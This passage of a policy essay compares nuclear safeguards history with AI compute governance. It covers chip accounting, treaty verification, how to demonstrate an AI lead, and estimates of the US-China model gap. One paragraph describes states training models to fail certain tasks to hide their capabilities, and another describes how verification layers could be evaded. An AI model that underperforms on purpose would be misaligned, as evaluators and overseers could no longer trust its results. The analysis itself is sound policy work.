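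For a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a standard error of 1% is 80 kg. By convention, inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, which puts the alarm threshold at 1.645 standard errors, or 132 kg. A loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors to set off the alarm 95% of the time, so the smallest loss inspectors can expect to catch is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities. A thief who took one significant quantity would raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

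In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a calculation of this kind for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant, with a result of 246 kg. The plant has still not begun regular operation. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the plant's operator expects to extract the first 0.6 tons of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to reach 3.2 tons a year in fiscal 2030. Even at that lower rate, the formula gives 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

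More frequent balances help against a sudden theft. If the plant in the example drew up a balance every month with the same 1% error, inspectors could expect to catch a loss of 22 kg. Frequent balances help less against someone who takes a little at a time, because an instrument that reads slightly high in January will probably still read slightly high in December, so some errors do not average out.

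Large gaps have appeared, and operators have taken years to explain them. At a fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, the material unaccounted for had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994, much of it powder stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million cleaning and replacing the equipment, and in late 1996 announced that the figure was below 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. The operator had said in 2001 that its near-real-time accounting was fully working, but nobody noticed the leak until about eight months after it began, when the plant's accountants did.

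The IAEA once used Miller's kind of calculation as a working standard but left it out of its 1991 criteria. Lyman writes that some saw the omission as a tightening of the rules, but it could also have been a way to hide how poor the method was. He would accept more false alarms, as airports do, for a better chance of catching a theft.

### Seals, cameras and swabs

Because the measurements are this loose, the IAEA supplements them with containment and surveillance. Inspectors seal containers and doors. Some seals are single-use wire loops, while others have a fiber-optic cable and a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Cameras record what happens between visits, and radiation detectors at doorways register nuclear material leaving.

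These devices can keep a measurement valid but cannot make it more accurate. If an inspector has weighed and sealed a container, an intact seal means that nobody has to weigh it again. In a working plant, seals and cameras make it harder to get plutonium out of the building, but they do not reduce the 1% error in measuring what flows through the pipes. If a seal is broken, inspectors have to measure again to find out whether any material is missing.

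All of this applies to sites that a government has declared. In the 1990s, after the discovery of secret nuclear work in several countries, the IAEA gained more power to look for undeclared sites. Inspectors wipe surfaces with clean cloth, and laboratories examine single particles about a thousandth of a millimeter across, which can reveal what someone handled there in the past. Even so, the IAEA's head of safeguards conceded that these powers would not guarantee finding every secret site. The agency says that absolute assurance is impossible, and it relies partly on governments' fear of early detection to deter cheating.

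### Counting operations

The basic formula for computation is simpler:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a job achieves in practice. At 40% utilization, a chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would therefore need about 32,000 such chips to finish in that time.

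Governments have already written limits of this kind into law. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report large training runs, until Washington revoked it in January 2025. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that both measures relied on figures companies reported themselves. Neither set up an independent technical way to check them.

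The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

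| Limit | Operations | Chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| EU AI Act, extra duties | 10²⁵ | 3,200 |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ | 320 |
| Scher and colleagues, approval and monitoring | 10²² | 3 |

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, roughly estimates that the United States has more than five million GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, dedicated to AI. If inspectors lost track of 1% of them, the 50,000 missing chips would be more than enough for a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To rule out a single such run, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.6% of the chips.

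This is less demanding than the nuclear goal. One significant quantity is 0.1% of the plutonium that passes through the example plant in a year, and inspectors there can miss more than 3% of it. But the tolerance for chips falls to 0.06% at the European threshold, and would fall to 0.006% under the ban that Scher and colleagues propose.

A missing chip can also perform more operations the longer it stays missing, whereas eight kilograms of stolen plutonium remains eight kilograms. The example run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so someone willing to wait a year could complete it with about 8,000 chips. An agreement would therefore need to count chip-hours as well as chips.

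### Easy to count, hard to watch

Chips are much easier to count than plutonium in a pipe. They are separate objects with serial numbers, and a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors would not have to check every chip in a building, either. The IAEA has a formula for how many items to examine in a large store:

sample size = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number of missing or fake ones that inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the highest chance they will accept of missing them all. Suppose a data center declares 100,000 chips, but 1,000 of them are missing or dummies. By this formula, an inspector who checks 230 at random has a 90% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that a dummy cannot pass the check. If so, a team could verify a very large site in a few days, with far more certainty than inspectors can have at a plutonium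 plant.

Chips outside declared sites are hard to detect because, unlike fissile material, they give off no telltale radiation and leave no particles on the walls for an inspector to collect. A registry would also start late, because companies have already sold millions of unregistered chips, and smugglers have taken an estimated several hundred thousand of them into China.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. They argue that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, while a covert data center may be hard to find. A developer might also be able to split a large training run across many small sites, none of which would look important.

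Finding a chip where it should be does not show what it has been used for. Plutonium diverted from civilian use to a bomb is no longer in the store, so the material balance may show the loss. A chip can be used for a forbidden training run one week and to answer customers' questions the next, and still be in its rack when the inspector arrives. Compute accounting therefore needs a record of the work done on the chips as well as an inventory of them, and that record is its least developed part.

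### Why thresholds go out of date

The significant quantity for plutonium was 8 kg when Miller wrote in 1990, and it still is, because the physics has not changed. A compute threshold, by contrast, goes out of date quickly because better algorithms and data let developers get the same ability from fewer operations. If the computation needed for a dangerous skill halved every year, a run that takes 32,000 chips now would take 4,000 in three years.

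In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest that an expert panel should revise the limits regularly and have the power to act fast. The panel would adjust the limits when a broad set of tests showed that a model matched earlier performance with less computation. They concede that such tests are still imprecise, so the limits would need a wide safety margin.

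There is also pressure to raise the threshold. Ansari writes that the computation behind leading models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed limit covers more and more models. He cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶. Regulators have reason to raise the number over time if they want to leave ordinary products alone, and to lower it if they want to keep a particular ability out of reach, so no single number can serve both aims for long.

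To address algorithmic progress, Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would prohibit some research on AI algorithms as well as restrict training. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research ban. The ban would close a gap, but it would lack the main advantage of regulating compute, which is that inspectors can count compute.

Inspectors need much stricter accounting if a training run can be split across several sites. A data center with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If each data center had to train alone, inspectors could leave almost a third of those hours unexplained and still rule out the 10²⁶ run. But if 50 such data centers could pool their work, the unexplained share across all of them would have to stay below 0.6%. The accounting therefore depends as much on how well training works over long distances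 as on the number of chips.

One response is to monitor much smaller sites. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the assumptions used above, that many chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would extend inspections to many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with leading models.

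Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

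Restrictions on training also don't cover what happens afterward. Pruet and colleagues explain that since late 2024 developers have been able to improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds, which lets it do some tasks it would otherwise fail. A model trained just under the limit may therefore do things the limit was meant to prevent, if its owner has enough chips to run it. More training after the first large run can have a similar effect.

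Inspectors would then have to watch every copy of the model in use, which Scher and Thiergart call difficult. They suggest preventing the weights from leaving a particular data center and monitoring it closely. This cannot work for an open-weight model, since copies are already widespread.

### The proposed checks and how ready they are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how inspectors could check such limits. It distinguishes two tasks, confirming that declared work was what its owner claims and showing that no large undeclared work took place. Its plan has six layers: features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

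Each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six. But the plan rests on published work and 18 expert interviews, and engineers have not yet built or stress-tested many of the devices. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around the chip, network and sensor layers until research advances substantially.

**Registries and visits.** Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a global registry that would track each chip from the factory through every later owner. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed there, much as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin this immediately if they were willing to let inspectors in.

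Large data centers use a lot of electricity, which utilities already meter, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from undeclared ones. Ansari rates these methods as ready for rough detection. On their own, they cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and no published study gives their false alarm rate. Nuclear accountants have had expected error figures for each type of plant since the 1970s. Without similar figures for power monitoring, nobody can work out how large a hidden training run it would miss.

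**Attestation by the chip.** A chip could prove roughly where it is by answering signals from several servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. It would sign its replies with a secret key, so the method fails if someone extracts the key. Chips could also count their own operations. The H100 already has such counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent.

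Other designs would build the meter into the chip as thousands of small security blocks, or put a separate processor beside the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's transistors, but Ansari cites a review that found no working prototypes and an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features. It would then take another four years for enough chips to have them. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the separate processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips.

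To let inspectors check its work, a data center could keep a private log of everything its chips do. Inspectors would pick parts of the log, rerun that work on computers both sides trust, and see whether the results match. They would then subtract the verified work from the total chip-hours and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. They would also need to know how efficiently each job could have run, because an operator could understate the chips' utilization on logged jobs and use the spare capacity for other work.

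Software can also use power use, network traffic and similar signals to estimate whether a job is AI training. In one test with cooperating operators, it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to deceive it. If the same error rate applied to chip-hours, the error for the American stock would be equivalent to 250,000 chips, enough for almost eight simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations. Classification may help inspectors decide where to look, but it is far too inaccurate to serve as the count.

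A large AI project employs many people who know what it is doing. Governments could set up whistleblower programs and interviews now, without new technology. How well these would work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, which is hard to judge in advance and probably varies a good deal between countries.

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. He would accept hardware that can be broken into, as long as it reveals tampering, as the IAEA's seals do. That standard is sensible because a government that has to break a device to cheat gives the other side some warning. It still requires devices that nobody has yet made at scale.

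Ansari cites an estimate that it would take five and a half to eight years to develop chips that meter themselves and get enough of them into use, longer than the four years the atomic monopoly lasted. He also warns that chip manufacturing may stay concentrated for only about as long as this work would take. To get a reliable count sooner, a leader would have to rely mainly on people inside data centers. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace the missing technology, though it would also expose more of each side's secrets.

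## Proving to a rival that the lead is real

Counting a country's chips shows how much computation it could do, but not how good its best model is, so the leader has to prove its model's quality in some other way. The United States proved beyond doubt that it had the atomic bomb within days in August 1945, but still gained very little from its monopoly.

### What Hiroshima and Bikini proved

*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), written in April, estimated that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. The Trinity test in July slightly exceeded that range, but it was secret, so it convinced mainly the people who had built the bomb. About a week later Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin, who knew about the project from his spies, showed little interest. The bombing of Hiroshima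 then made the weapon's effect plain to everyone.

Three days after Nagasaki, the US government released an official account of the bomb project, written by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics and the methods of producing bomb material, but not how the bomb itself worked. Groves wanted it partly to set the limit on what his scientists could discuss in public. The report made the American achievement credible to physicists everywhere and showed them which production methods had worked. A Russian translation came out early in 1946. The report's value to the Soviet program is hard to separate from that of espionage, which saved the program a year or two, according to Burr (2009).

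In July 1946 the United States exploded two more bombs, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, against a fleet of more than 90 target ships. It invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones. The first bomb missed its aim point and sank only five ships, and some observers left less frightened than when they arrived. The second, exploded underwater, contaminated much of the fleet with radioactivity. A writer in *Pravda* said the first test, held 17 days after Baruch's speech, had undermined belief in American talk of disarmament.

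### A secret and very small arsenal

The US government hid the size of its nuclear stockpile, possibly because the stockpile was so small at first. The figures in the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) start from almost nothing. Gartner's figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher in every year but also start from almost nothing.

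| Year | Bombs, Department of Energy | Bombs, Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The United States could have used even fewer bombs than this at short notice. In April 1947 David Lilienthal, chairman of the new Atomic Energy Commission, brought President Truman a report on the program. The number of bombs was left blank, and Lilienthal told him the figure aloud. According to the report, none of the bombs was assembled. The civilian teams that used to assemble them had broken up, and the military had not finished training replacements. The Department of Energy's official history describes Truman as visibly shocked. Two weeks later he asked Lilienthal to keep a related memorandum, with the numbers added in ink, because it was too sensitive for the White House files.

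Congress knew little more. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that in January 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the new chairman of its atomic energy committee, said he did not know whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Officials offered reassurance instead of numbers. In April 1947 Lilienthal had signed a statement that the supply was "not adequate to meet the security requirements of the United States". In the spring of 1948, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948), members of Congress reported that he had told them in secret testimony of "an adequate supply", without giving figures. The stockpile was growing fast by then, so he may have believed it.

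The United States tried a firmer bluff that summer, after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. It sent B-29s, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain, but none had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. The blockade lasted until the following May.

### Why belief brought no concessions

"Atomic diplomacy" means using the nuclear monopoly to win political concessions. The historian Gar Alperovitz argued in a 1965 book of that name that American leaders bombed Japan largely to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Most historians think the main purpose was to end the war, though many accept that some officials, including Byrnes, also hoped for this effect on the Soviets.

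US Secretary of State James Byrnes tried to use the atomic monopoly as diplomatic leverage in September 1945, when the foreign ministers of the wartime allies met in London. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended without agreement. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Stalin took the weapon very seriously but expected Washington to use it for political pressure, and thought that giving way once would invite more pressure. In Holloway's view, the bomb probably made Stalin more careful about starting a war and less willing to compromise.

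Stalin also had a good idea of the bomb's limits. In September 1946 he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, but could not decide a war because there were not enough of them, and that the monopoly would not last long. He was right about both the shortage and the monopoly. The demonstration had convinced him that the weapon was real. But he did not believe that the United States had enough bombs to defeat him, or that it would start a war to get its way, and nothing at Hiroshima or Bikini could have convinced him of either.

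### How the United States detected the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union, by contrast, wanted to keep its first test secret. Burr explains that Moscow feared giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own program.

The United States detected the first Soviet bomb test because it had begun looking before most of its experts expected one. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked about monitoring in April 1947, a week after his appointment. *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, 1996) notes that Oppenheimer and Groves still thought a Soviet bomb was a decade away. By the spring of 1949 the Air Force was flying regular patrols with filters that could catch radioactive dust.

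On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska brought back a filter that set off the system's 112th alert. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. More flights followed, including British ones north of Scotland, and the Navy found radioactive traces in rainwater collected in Alaska and Washington. Chemists worked out that the source was a plutonium bomb, and tracing the winds back dated the explosion to between 27 and 29 August. On 20 September, CIA analysts repeated their estimate that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

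Radioactive dust was proof that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, but it didn't reveal how many more the Soviets had. Moscow responded to the discovery by trying to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. The U.S. Air Force assumed that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the northwestern United States, although the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

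### What can show a lead in AI

Unlike a nuclear test, an AI model leaves no radioactive dust for rivals to detect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps points out that AI also has no visible indicators like missile counts, because progress lies in data, private code and private computing clusters. She thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than the technology itself, and wants states to reveal enough information, such as test results and the size of their computing clusters, for others to follow their progress. However, the size of a country's clusters shows only what it could build, not what it has built.

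A public release is the most convincing signal of a lead, because the rival's own engineers can use the model. But it usually understates the lead, since the developer often has a better model in testing by then. It also gives rivals something to imitate.

A solution to an old mathematical problem is also hard to fake. Anyone competent can check it, sometimes with a computer, and if experts had failed for decades, the model had no answer to copy. The developer can publish the proof without releasing the model. But readers cannot tell how many other problems the model failed to solve, or how much computation and human help it needed. Skill at mathematics is also only indirect evidence of an ability to win a war. Results in cryptography are more direct evidence. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* (July 2026), the American company Anthropic described an improved attack that one of its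 models had found on HAWK, a scheme for proving who sent a digital message.

Outside evaluators have less to gain from exaggerating than a developer does. Their results still show only the minimum a model can do, since it may do better with more time to compute. A rival government may also distrust the evaluator. Reports of unreleased models are the weakest evidence, because companies want to impress investors and customers, and a rival can't check the claims unless the model or something it has made is released.

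None of this would show strategic superiority. The former navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it. A rival could accept that an American model was the best in the world and still doubt that American forces could use it effectively.

### The Mythos announcement

The closest thing to a public demonstration so far came on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports that roughly 50 organizations had access, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. They were to use it to find and repair flaws in important software.

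*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents the company's evidence. Its previous model had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws that nobody had reported, including one that had been in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Contractors reviewed 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them.

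More than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that withholding them made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They partly solved this problem by publishing hashes of the descriptions. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and in practice nobody can produce a different document with the same hash. Anthropic could therefore release a full description months later, and anyone could confirm that the company had held it in April. This would prove that Anthropic knew of the flaw then, but not that a model had found it without help.

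Governments reacted quickly to Anthropic's Mythos model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell discussed it with the heads of the largest American banks (bne IntelliNews, *Anthropic's Mythos AI model triggers crisis meetings among top global officials*, 2026). At the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us" (The Irish Times, *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests and found a step up over earlier leading models (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

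On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order covered even the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The department withdrew the order on 30 June. For an observer in Beijing, the order was probably better evidence of a lead than Anthropic's announcement. A company may gain from a frightening claim, but a government that only wanted to impress a rival would be less likely to shut down its own country's leading product.

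Chinese officials did believe the lead was real. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, relaying a Bloomberg report from August, says they saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon and resented that China could not use it even for ordinary purposes. They drafted countermeasures, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington moved first. They also wanted a friendly tone for AI talks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. Fei (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Talk About Worms*, reports that the two sides considered a hotline for serious AI incidents. Fear of the technology may have helped prompt this, but a hotline would require China to give up very little. China's response resembles Stalin's in that believing the lead was real led to preparations to resist.

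### What a demonstration gives away

The bombing of Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible, which had been the most valuable secret about it. The Mythos announcement likewise showed rivals what was possible, and it also described the method. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the model's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, not from specific training. They gave the model a program and a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a flaw. A rival reading this would learn that it could get the same ability by building a better general model, without any special technique.

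In June a new model from China's Z.AI matched the latest American models at finding security flaws, though it lagged at other tasks, according to researchers cited in OODA Loop's *China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race*. Z.AI had probably made much of its progress before the April announcement, because ten weeks is a short time to build such a model from the hint it gave. The announcement may therefore have done the leader little harm, but the timing also suggests that the leader had little time to bargain.

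Demonstrating a cyber ability can also make it useless, which was not true of the atomic bomb. Exploding a bomb at Bikini did not help any city defend itself against the next one. If a leader shows a rival how it could break into a particular system, the rival can repair the flaw or disconnect the system, and the leader loses that means of attack. Keeping the ability secret preserves it but gives the leader nothing to bargain with.

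The side in the lead is tempted to hint at more than it has. Lilienthal's vague assurance and the bombers in Britain carried little risk of exposure because outsiders could not count the bombs, and outsiders cannot inspect an unreleased model either. But a successful bluff may still be dangerous. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks its rival is about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent. The state would feel this whether or not the rival really had that ability.

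A country can also pretend to be weaker than it is. It could submit an older model for testing, limit the time the model has to think, or train it to fail at certain tasks. A leader can still prove its strength with a high score on a well-guarded test, but a low score does not prove that an ability is absent. This is a serious obstacle to an agreement under which both sides must show that they have not built something.

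### Proving that a defense works

One successful attack proves that an attack is possible. A defense has to stop every attack, including those that nobody has thought of, so no single demonstration can prove that it works. If a defense stops all of *n* independent test attacks, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence, is:

highest failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

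If a system withstands 300 test attacks, its true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once. The calculation assumes that real attackers resemble the test attackers, which a rival with its own secret methods has good reason to doubt. For some software, a mathematical proof can rule out a class of flaws, but only those that its assumptions cover.

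An AI's value for defense can take much longer to prove than its value for attack. In April, Anthropic could demonstrate that its model Mythos had found serious flaws, but developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit most in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage until then. A leader that offered to protect its rival during that period could not yet prove that it was able to.

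### What a private demonstration would need

A leader could avoid some of these drawbacks by showing its abilities to the rival's experts in private. The rival would have to set the tasks, since otherwise the leader could prepare the answers or pick its best result from a thousand attempts. The rival's engineers might write several hundred new programs with hidden flaws and hand them over on the day of the test. The leader's model would find and repair the flaws within a few hours, too fast for a team of people. Because the programs would be new, neither side would have to expose its real systems, and asking for repairs would test the skill that matters for defense.

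The leader would run the model on its own machines and show the visitors only the results. It would also limit the number of tasks, so that the visitors could not collect enough output to imitate the model. Both sides could exchange hashes of the tasks and answers before or during the demonstration, to settle later disputes about whether anyone had changed them. The visitors should include people whom their own leaders trust. One expert told Pruet and colleagues that American officials suffer from a "visceral belief gap" more than a lack of information, and a written report is unlikely to close such a gap in Beijing.

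Even after a perfect demonstration, the rival would still have to decide how to respond. Stalin believed the bomb was real and built his own, because he had no reason to think that cooperation would make him safer. The AI leader would have to pair its proof with a promise the rival could check, such as early access to the repairs or limits on its own use of the model. The rival would also weigh the offer against how long it would need to build such a model itself.

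## How long the lead lasts: four years against a gap of months

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months after the first American test on 16 July 1945. Most estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese AI models one to eight months behind the best American ones. AI models improve with every release and have no single threshold like a first bomb test, so the length of an AI lead depends a great deal on what people measure and when.

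### Forecasts of the first Soviet bomb

American forecasts of the first Soviet bomb ranged from about three years to about twenty.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | by 1948 |
| Franck Report | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Groves | 1945 | 1955 to 1965 |
| Central Intelligence Group | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | July 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |
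| CIA | September 1949 | mid-1953 |

The Franck Report, written in June 1945 by seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, argued against using the bomb on Japan without warning. It estimated that other nations might take three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw even if the United States kept working hard. The first forecast was nearly right, as the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years later.

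The Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's forerunner, estimated a range of dates for the first Soviet bomb, centered about five years away. In July 1948 the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told Truman that the most probable date was mid-1953, again five years away. A month earlier, Soviet engineers had started up a reactor in the Urals to make plutonium for the bomb. The analysts had very little evidence from inside the Soviet program, and their estimate of the time remaining hardly changed as the program advanced.

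The scientists came closer because they asked how long a capable country would need once it knew that a bomb was possible. The Americans had taken about three years, and Soviet physicists were good enough to repeat the work. Groves put more weight on the scarcity of rich uranium ore and the weakness of Soviet industry. He was wrong about the ore, and a government that put the bomb ahead of almost everything else could make up for much of the industrial weakness. Spying also helped, but if it saved the Soviets a year or two, they would still have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without it, well before the date the CIA considered most probable.

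The dates of the first American and Soviet reactors would have given a very good forecast of the first Soviet bomb test. American physicists started their first reactor on 2 December 1942, and Soviet physicists started theirs on 25 December 1946, four years and 23 days later. Adding the same interval to the date of the first American bomb test gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the Soviet test. The match is partly luck, and American analysts did not know about the Soviet reactor at the time. But it shows how much a single reliable fact about the follower's progress can improve a forecast.

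### Backward-looking and forward-looking gaps

That comparison used a backward-looking gap to estimate a forward-looking one. The two can differ a lot.

Suppose the leader's best AI model scores 100 in January, 110 in July and 130 in December, while the follower's best scores 110 in December. The leader had that score in July, so the backward-looking gap is five months. If the follower gains two points a month, it will need ten more months to reach 130, so the forward-looking gap is ten months. The gaps would be equal if both sides had improved at the same steady pace, but here the leader has sped up.

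The 49 months of the atomic monopoly were a forward-looking gap, the time the follower took to match the leader, which nobody could know until it was over. Most published figures for AI are backward-looking. They measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, which requires only past test results. The seven-month figure therefore describes an AI lead that the follower has already made up, while the 49 months cover the whole atomic lead. The current AI lead will turn out longer than the published figure if American progress is accelerating, and shorter if Chinese progress is accelerating.

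### Tests and votes

The estimate with the longest record comes from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Epoch AI finds that American developers have made every leading model since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

Individual scores are less certain than these averages suggest. In July 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that scored 145, with a margin of error of three points either way. An American model had scored 144 in the spring, and the best one available in July scored 147, so Alibaba's model could have been about four months behind or level with the leader.

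The US government tests Chinese models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, on nine tests covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It used a statistical method developed for school exams, which treats each model as a student and each task as a question:

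chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The method finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. DeepSeek's model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on CAISI's scale, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) found the Chinese model, released in June, comparable to an American model from December 2025, a gap of six months.

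The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed". It relies on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1,464, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*. The American lead was therefore 2.7%.

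That percentage has little meaning, because these ratings have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing a single vote. The difference in points is more useful:

chance of winning a vote = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference / 400))

For 39 points this comes to about 56%. The two models were close only in how much voters liked their answers. Many people ask questions that both models can answer well, and voters may not notice an error in a long calculation.

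### The newest Chinese models

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to 12 months, and that these estimates now looked too high. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* cites a report that goes further, "China has caught up in frontier AI", by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

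*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on the main index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's index. scaling01 prefers Epoch AI's index because it accounts for how hard each test is, while nearly three-fifths of the Artificial Analysis index consisted of agent tasks and short coding problems.

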